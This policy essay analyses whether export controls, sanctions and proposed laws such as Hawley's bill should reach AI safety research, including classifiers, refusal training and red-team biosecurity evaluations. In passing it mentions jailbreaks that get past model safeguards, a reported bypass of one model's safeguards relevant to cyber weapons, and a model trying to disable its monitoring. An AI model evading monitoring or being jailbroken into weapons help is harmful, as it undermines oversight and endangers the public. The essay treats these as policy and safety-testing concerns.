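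The Wassenaar entry on network surveillance is a worse fit because software that reads one chatbot company's own logs does not inspect a carrier-class network and would not normally map people's relationships.

The United States has copied that entry into its own control list, so the flagging system would probably be EAR99. An American company could then sell it to a foreign police force without a licence, unless the force were on the Entity List. The abandoned 2024 proposal on foreign security services would not have required a licence for the software alone, because its licence requirement covered only items on the Commerce Control List. Its separate restriction on support by Americans might have covered helping the police to operate the system.

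BIS could also act against the seller, as it did with Sandvine. It could put a foreign company on the Entity List for supplying repressive governments with flagging systems, even if no control list described the product.

### Direct controls on AI models

The United States came closest to a list-based control on advanced AI models in general with 4E091, its 2025 entry on model weights. According to a legal briefing published by JD Supra, the entry required a licence worldwide but covered only models that had unpublished weights and were trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations).

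The entry would rarely have covered a separate safety classifier, which normally takes far less computing power to train than the model it protects. It would have covered the refusals a developer had trained into a very large closed model, because those are part of the weights. A company sending such a model abroad for safety testing would have needed a licence or an exception, whether or not the model had safeguards.

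The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to restrict help with training. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* added a red flag for companies that rent out computing power, which applied if they would be helping to train a model covered by 4E091 for a company headquartered in certain destinations.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the GAO whether the press release counted as a rule.

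The November 2026 rule that removed the entry adds no new control on model weights. Its remote-access restrictions cover computing power, and BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". A government worried about censorship might have decided differently, since a system that chooses what people see can also hide a dissident's posts. BIS wanted to stop the training of powerful models, and the rule does not regulate how a platform ranks political speech.

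BIS had briefly used another method in June 2026, the "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company at once and without public consultation. On 12 June Anthropic received one requiring a licence for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, to access two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

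The dispute was about safety techniques. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the partner had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also reveal. If officials treat weak safeguards as grounds for an export control, how well a company trains its model to refuse harmful requests can determine whether it may sell the model abroad.

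Lawyers disagreed about whether access to a model is an export. Rozenshtein explains that weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. They only send messages to Anthropic's servers and get answers. Harvard Law Review points out that under a 2016 BIS rule, potential access to technology alone is not a "release". The government could reply that a competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this makes access an export, because BIS does not treat sharing machine-readable object code as a deemed export even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

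Rozenshtein also considered whether individual answers could be controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop a listed item. This would make a detailed answer about building intrusion tools easier to control than a poem from the same model, but it would not obviously justify a ban on all foreign access. Outside safety testers would also be affected if access to a model were an export. Anthropic might need to obtain a licence before a British researcher in London could test whether the model's refusals worked.

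The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. In a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026), it wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports. Digital Journal's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026) reported that a few days earlier the government had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. The withdrawal restored access but did not settle whether the original order was lawful.

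Congress may extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled American technology. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. Even if the bill became law, it might affect a safety classifier that is not on a control list only if the customer or its intended use already triggered a licence requirement.

### Controlled information in safety tests

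Export controls can already restrict safety research when a test produces controlled information. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how this can happen when companies test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Evaluators ask the model to design pathogen sequences, write laboratory instructions or plan how to acquire materials. They record the model's answers and how easily they got past its safeguards.

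The EAR control proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins, including Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin. If a model gives a detailed new method for making ricin, that answer may be controlled technology. An American tester who shows it to a colleague from a country to which its export requires a licence could be making a deemed export, even if both are in the United States. The safety method itself may be unrestricted, since the control applies to the biological information the test produces.

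The exclusions for published information and fundamental research give limited protection, because companies usually keep dangerous test results confidential. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a model trained entirely on public data can combine facts in ways none of its sources did, and the combination may be new controlled information. A tester therefore cannot assume that an answer is uncontrolled just because the model learned from public websites.

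Under the EAR, the need for a licence can depend on the recipient's nationality. American companies can share certain controlled biological technology without a licence with people from the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological weapons. That covers British and Canadian evaluators in many cases. China is not a member, so a company might need a licence to share the same technology with a Chinese researcher on its own staff.

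The State Department's rules for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter. They cover technical data about biological agents specially designed or modified for military use. An American evaluator may need government authorisation to discuss with a British colleague how a model could help weaponise anthrax, because the ITAR exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia exclude this kind of information.

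A licence can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish their tests within weeks. They can either use only American evaluators, delay the model's release or risk a violation. Agencies can grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named people, which would reduce the delay for a permanent team. These authorisations help less when a test unexpectedly needs a new foreign specialist.

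The EAR's restrictions on US persons add another risk, because they forbid any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues believe good-faith testing should not count, but they argue researchers need BIS to confirm this. Without that confirmation, someone who gets a model to describe a weapon in order to repair the model's safeguards could worry about breaking the law.

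In an October 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences. OpenAI had a commercial interest in lighter rules, and neither its request nor the legal analysis documents any test that a company abandoned because of the existing ones. The legal problem is still specific, because confidential tests can plainly produce information that the rules describe.

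Bloomfield and colleagues propose clearer guidance and a narrow exception for approved organisations, with staff screening and records that the government could inspect. Like the Wassenaar exemption for vulnerability disclosure, the exception would protect exchanges made for a defensive purpose. A company could be responsible for a deemed export under the present rules if its public model gave controlled biological information to a foreign user, so a useful side effect of these rules is that they give the company another reason to test the model and train it to refuse such requests.

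### What a new rule could still reach

Governments could extend some controls without passing new laws. BIS can add a buyer to the Entity List and require a licence to send it unpublished prompts, custom classifiers and private training methods. An EU member state could add a specific type of content filter to its national control list for human rights reasons, even if the filter did not meet the definition of a cyber-surveillance item. Neither step would require all the Wassenaar members to agree.

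Other extensions would need further government action. BIS would have to write a new control to require licences for safety classifiers regardless of the buyer, and either BIS or Congress would have to settle how the rules apply to moderation provided through remote access. The EU would need to amend its regulation to cover advice that supports repression. A Wassenaar entry on AI moderation would require consensus, and its wording would have to cover filters used for censorship but exclude those that block instructions for making weapons.

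American law may also limit controls on publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections anyway. A research paper is much more clearly speech, so requiring a licence to publish one would face a more obvious constitutional challenge.

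No rule could recover what researchers have already released. The main papers on preference training appeared between 2017 and 2022, and developers around the world have learned from them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise notes that nobody can recall open model weights after release, and that users can retrain them to remove safeguards. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government might restrict the next version of an open safety classifier or stop the developer from privately helping a censor. But a ministry that has already downloaded the current version can keep using it and change the classifier's policy.

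## Whether human-rights controls should extend to AI safety research

Some safety work that governments could still restrict, such as custom classifiers and private advice, would help a censor. Most arguments for and against restricting it come from older disputes over surveillance equipment.

Rights groups' positions in those disputes do not establish a position on safety research. Human Rights Watch wants the EU to make surveillance exporters investigate their customers, and Access Now wanted stricter terms for Sandvine's removal from the Entity List. Neither demand implies that refusal training should require an export licence, and both groups objected to the first American proposal on intrusion software in 2015. The Human Rights Foundation's criticism of Western research ties is closer to a position on safety research, but its examples concern surveillance.

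### The case for extension

BIS listed Sandvine because Egypt used its equipment to block news websites. Suppose an American company sold the Egyptian government a chatbot filter and helped officials write a policy against criticism of the president. Egyptians who could not open a news site might ask a chatbot about the same story, and the filter would block the answer. If supplying the website-blocking equipment justifies a restriction, supplying the filter seems to justify one too. An exemption for anything called a safety technique would also let sellers avoid the controls by giving censorship tools that name.

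But BIS restricted Sandvine because of its customers. It did not restrict research on deep packet inspection, which engineers could still publish and teach. The case therefore supports controls on particular buyers and sellers of AI filters, but gives little support to controls on the methods.

Complicity is a separate concern because it does not depend on results. An engineer who teaches a security ministry to make its chatbot refuse questions about a massacre shares responsibility for the censorship, even if the ministry could have hired someone else. Leaving the decision to each company also penalises scrupulous companies, which may lose contracts to competitors. A legal ban removes that disadvantage, at least among companies in the same country.

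However, people are less responsible for abuses to which they are only distantly connected. A researcher who publishes a paper on refusals does not know who will use it, and one who sends a draft to a Chinese university has only a remote connection to whatever the university's graduates later do. The complicity argument is therefore a strong objection to knowing, direct help, but not to ordinary scientific exchange.

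Skilled help is also useful to a censor. Papers explain how preference training works but leave out much of what makes it work well. An experienced adviser knows how to stop a model from refusing harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones. A censor needs that skill because a chatbot that refuses every question about history is of little use to the public. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that governments in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran, among others, have intervened in language models or tried to build their own to suit a political agenda. Governments without a large AI industry have the most to gain from a foreign adviser.

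A government denied AI safety research on human-rights grounds could turn to a Chinese supplier instead, or add hidden instructions and a keyword filter to an open model, which takes little skill. China needs foreign help least, since chatbots from DeepSeek and Baidu already refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Denying help would probably matter more in Belarus than in China, although China dominates the political debate in Washington.

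### The case against extension

The main papers on refusal training are public, so a control on the method would mostly burden people who obey it. In 2020, Flynn advised against new controls on general-purpose AI software in work for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), arguing that they were unlikely to succeed. Supporters of controls can reply that a ministry that has read every paper may still want someone to train its classifier on local slang, and that a government can prohibit that service.

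Broad wording would also deter defensive work. The first Wassenaar text on intrusion software led a sponsor to withdraw from a hacking contest, and NeurIPS briefly rejected papers that American law allowed it to publish. A legal definition of "moderation technology" would make university lawyers similarly cautious. Governments could limit the damage by naming recipients and exempting defensive purposes, though the Wassenaar members took four years to adopt such exemptions.

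A further objection is that unsafe models endanger people outside the country that built them. People everywhere have reason to want Chinese models to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Ball and Hackemann argue that, without safeguards, criminals and terrorists could use models much more easily, and that the stakes rise as AI systems act with less human oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the United States has a direct interest in better safeguards on those models.

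Chinese developers have their own reasons to prevent such attacks, and many can build safeguards without American help. Anyone with the weights of an open model can also train it to stop refusing requests. Sharing safety methods is therefore less useful, but it still has some benefit because many people use a model as its developer released it.

The risk of helping a censor also varies with what researchers share. A general method for making a model refuse requests reliably works equally well whether the requests are about weapons or politics. A secret test of whether a model can help produce a particular pathogen is of little use to a censor, because its questions are about biology. A report that a model has tried to disable its monitoring is of even less use. A government worried about censorship therefore has little reason to restrict tests of specific dangers or reports of accidents.

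China's government objects that Washington applies its principles selectively. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry's complaint of a "double standard" over distillation, or training on another model's answers. The ministry called it a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. That dispute concerns intellectual property, but the complaint has some merit for human rights too. The White House held off on blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

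Ball and Hackemann report that the Trump administration pressed American companies to remove instructions on diversity from their models, and that Elon Musk had his company's chatbot, Grok, changed to reflect his political views. Export controls cannot address either problem.

Still, BIS has also used human rights grounds in cases that did not involve rivals. It listed Sandvine, a Canadian company, because of its business with the government of Egypt, a long-standing American security partner. Selective enforcement is also a better argument for publishing criteria than for having no controls.

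### Auditing, competing models and awareness

Ball and Hackemann reject a halt to alignment research, and none of their proposals is an export control. They want developers to disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They note that the EU's AI Act already requires companies to give authorities information about training methods and data, and they suggest extending that duty.

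Disclosure does not help when the government is the censor. One proposal for such cases is a set of standard tests that outsiders can run on a finished model without its developer's cooperation. Existing tests cover narrow subjects, such as Chinese censorship or historical figures. Tests of political bias often use a left-right scale from one country, which may not detect a model that favours authoritarian rule.

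Such tests could expose censorship, but they could also help censors. If auditors published 10,000 questions that an uncensored model should answer, a regulator could use them to find the forbidden questions that a domestic chatbot still answers. The auditors could keep some questions secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to check their results.

Ball and Hackemann also favour competition among models, because no single model will be neutral and users need alternatives. This works best where governments allow a choice. As Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, Western models are not available in China, so a user in Shanghai might learn from an audit that a local chatbot censors its answers but have no lawful replacement. Competition could still protect people elsewhere. A company that sells worldwide may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone to save the cost of separate versions,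 but its customers could switch to a rival.

Ball and Hackemann's third proposal is to raise awareness. Short lessons in media literacy have helped people recognise misinformation, and they expect similar teaching to help users recognise biased or censored answers. They also ask researchers to discuss misuse honestly in their papers, but an analysis of the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 found that most authors treated the subject superficially and stressed the benefits of their work.

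Ball and Hackemann consider two opposing views. Some libertarians might want to end alignment research altogether and regard jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, as "freedom insurance", much like software for reaching blocked websites. Other critics might think the danger is exaggerated, because a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models. The jailbreak argument complicates any exemption for defensive work. If an American tester tells a Chinese developer how users get past its model's refusals, the developer can use that information to block answers about Tiananmen Square as well as answers about weapons.

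### Senator Hawley's bill

The broadest American proposal, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would prohibit nearly all AI research ties with China. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 29 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's success alarmed American investors. He wanted to protect "American economic superiority" by "cutting China off from American ingenuity", according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*.

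The bill has three main parts. The first bans imports and exports of AI technology and intellectual property between the United States and China. The second makes it a crime for Americans to conduct AI research in China or with a Chinese "entity of concern", or to transfer information about AI research to or from one. That term covers the Chinese government and every Chinese university, research laboratory and company. The third part bans investment in certain Chinese companies that work on AI.

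Organisations that broke the research ban could face fines of up to $100 million, and individuals up to $1 million. Offenders would also lose federal grants and contracts and could not receive new federal funding for five years. The bill would add the offence to the "aggravated felonies" in immigration law, so a convicted researcher with a green card could face deportation.

Human rights are a criterion only in the investment ban, which applies to Chinese AI companies that support the country's strategy of using civilian technology for the military, help develop surveillance or are "implicated in human rights abuses". The research ban has no such test and no exemption for safety work or published results. An American professor who worked with a colleague at Tsinghua University on detecting deceptive models would break it, even if they published everything. An American who helped Belarus build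 a censored chatbot would break it only if a Chinese organisation took part.

Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argue that the export ban would also cover public code. They believe the law would treat it as an export if a Chinese laboratory downloaded a program that an American researcher had posted. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations for the ban and might restore an exclusion for published work, but the bill does not require it to. The bill defines AI so broadly that Gupta and Reddie think the definition covers all existing software.

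They also estimate how much collaboration is at risk. By their figures, 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese ones have an American co-author, which suggests that American research relies more on these ties. WIRED's much lower count covered only one conference, NeurIPS 2025, and included only papers with authors from institutions in both countries. Neither figure shows how much of the joint work concerned safety.

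Gupta and Reddie doubt that the government could enforce the bill, because the teams that would monitor compliance are small and have too little AI expertise. They also criticise it for leaving "human rights abuses" undefined and suggest using an existing legal definition of gross violations. They expected Congress to reject the bill without major changes. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026.

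### Free-speech limits in American law

Under NSDD-189, a presidential directive issued in 1985, federal agencies are to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Gupta and Reddie warn that Hawley's bill would overturn this protection. Congress can do that, because a statute overrides a presidential directive, but it cannot override the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

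The closest precedents come from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. The government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the new hearing. The ruling therefore does not bind later courts.

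In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said the government may have more room to regulate code than ordinary writing because code also makes a computer do something. A safety classifier would raise the same difficulty because its code both expresses ideas and performs a function.

Advice to a named organisation has less protection than published research. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations, even though the Americans who challenged it wanted to teach a Kurdish armed group to use international law peacefully. The Court stressed that the law left people free to speak independently on any subject, including in support of the group.

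Congress could use this distinction to write a control on safety research. A ban on privately training a police ministry's staff would resemble the law in *Holder*, while a ban on publishing the same lesson would resemble the system that Bernstein challenged. The *Holder* judgment relied heavily on the danger of terrorism, so a court might demand more justification when the harm is censorship abroad.

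Ball and Hackemann think that in the United States, the First Amendment would probably prevent the government from requiring models to censor, but might protect a company that shapes its own model's answers to suit its owner's politics.

### Four designs for a control

A government could add moderation software to its export control list, adopt a catch-all control like the EU's, prohibit hands-on help to named abusers, or rely on voluntary checks.

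| Design | Reach | Cost to safety work | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed category for moderation software | All buyers in the countries it covers, but probably not published software | High, because censors and safety teams use the same tools | Weak, because the software looks the same whatever its policy |
| EU-style catch-all | Any buyer the exporter knows will use the item for repression | Moderate to high, depending on what counts as knowledge | Weak, because it relies on exporters to report their own customers |
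| Bar on hands-on help to named abusers | Named organisations only, but including advice | Low if the list is short and the exemptions are clear | Moderate for companies and universities, weak for private consultants |
| Voluntary due diligence | Anyone willing to take part, including for services and open releases | Usually low, though cautious lawyers can raise it | None in law |

Drafting a listed category would be hard. An entry for software "specially designed to block text under a written policy" would cover spam filters, parental controls and every safety classifier. An entry limited to software designed to block political speech would miss a general classifier whose customer adds the political policy after delivery. Openly released software would probably fall outside the entry too, unless the government controlled it despite publication, as the United States does with some encryption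 software.

The EU's catch-all control depends on how the buyer intends to use the item, which suits a tool with two uses. To cover censorship, the EU would have to widen its definition beyond covert surveillance and extend the rule to technical assistance. The knowledge test would then cause problems in China, where regulations have, since August 2023, required public AI services to follow "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens state authority. An exporter who improves the refusals of any public Chinese chatbot therefore has reason to know that the developer may use the improvement for censorship.

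If that general knowledge counted, the catch-all would nearly ban helping Chinese developers with refusals of any kind. If regulators demanded evidence about the particular customer, as the EU guidelines do by requiring "positive knowledge", few exports would need a licence. A compromise would require notice only when the work itself concerned politics, for example when a customer supplied a list of banned names. Customers could avoid this requirement by asking for a general system and adding the names themselves.

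A ban on hands-on help would cover work that a public paper cannot replace, such as training a censor's staff, adapting a classifier to the censor's policy or fixing a system that lets too much through. The Treasury can already impose a stricter ban. In July 2020 it placed the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau on the SDN list over human rights abuses, so an American consultant cannot advise the bureau on model refusals or almost anything else. A narrower ban could prohibit help with censorship and surveillance but still let Americans warn a listed body about a dangerous model.

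Such a bar would be easier to follow than the other legal controls because a laboratory could check a name against the list before starting work. Contracts, payments and travel would leave records for investigators. A listed ministry could still hire advisers through a private contractor, so the rule would have to cover help that an adviser knows is for a listed body. The rule would also apply only in the countries that adopted it, so firms elsewhere, such as in China, could offer the same service.

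The exemptions would need as much care as the prohibition. An exemption for published work is straightforward. An exemption for reporting safety failures would sometimes help a censor, as the jailbreak example shows, but without it the prohibition would discourage warnings about weapons and cyberattacks. The government could limit this exemption to failures that threaten people's safety, which would exclude reports that a chatbot had answered a political question. Some general jailbreaks would get past refusals of both dangerous and political requests, so officials would have to accept that the exemption would help the censor somewhat.

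Voluntary due diligence is the least burdensome option. A developer could ask who will write the moderation policy, refuse customers with a record of jailing critics, and reserve the right to end support. These checks could cover services that export law does not, such as a classifier that customers use through the developer's servers. But a company that wanted the sale could ignore them. The superficial impact statements at NeurIPS also suggest that a required form would achieve little if nobody acted on the answers.

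Of the four options, the ban on hands-on help best fits the complicity argument and interferes least with safety research. Its benefit would probably be modest. It would keep Americans from directly assisting known censors and might slow governments that lack their own specialists, but it would do little to change what Chinese chatbots refuse.

### The US–China dialogue and the technology theft sanctions

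In the second half of 2026, US policy moved towards sharing some safety methods with China, even as Washington threatened Chinese developers over alleged theft. On 22 July, US officials accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Bessent warned of sanctions. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) reported that BIS was also investigating whether Chinese firms were illegally using advanced American chips, and that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to Chinese models in retaliation.

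Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" a planned AI dialogue and the September meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, depending on how many companies Washington targeted and how it punished them. On 9 September China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

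Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system at talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that chip export controls were not part of the discussion. Five days later the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both governments, which scheduled the next exchange for November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

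The United States then imposed sanctions under a 2022 law against the theft of American intellectual property. On 19 October the Treasury blocked the property of a Beijing venture capital fund, Miracle Plus RMB Fund I, and banned all transactions with it except importing goods (Mr. Sanctions, *October 19, 2026*, 2026). The fund is not on the SDN list, but these restrictions are nearly as broad as those on listed entities. They go much further than the Entity List restrictions on SenseTime, which do not prevent Americans from providing it with most services. In this case, an allegation of theft led to harsher restrictions than SenseTime received over repression in Xinjiang.

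Treasury Secretary Bessent described the November agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A broad control on safety techniques would restrict the exchange he was proposing. Governments could exempt their own officials, but companies hold many of the unpublished methods and would need permission to share them.

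A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had still said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips and remote computing.

In the clearest result on AI from Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a wider agreement on safety but gave no details of the guardrails. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI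 Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The governments do not appear to have held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November or announced that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Threats and sanctions over technology have not ended the dialogue so far, although they may have limited what each side will share. Triolo's warning depended on the scale of American action, and the administration had held back some of the measures most likely to provoke Beijing, including the DeepSeek listing.

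Existing export controls could already limit what companies contribute to the incident channel. An American company could warn the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that the academy's model helps with cyberattacks, but it would need a licence to send the secret prompts, and without them the academy would know little about what to repair. The Wassenaar exemption for vulnerability disclosure would not remove this requirement, because the exemption applies only to the technology in the intrusion software entry and does not override the Entity List.
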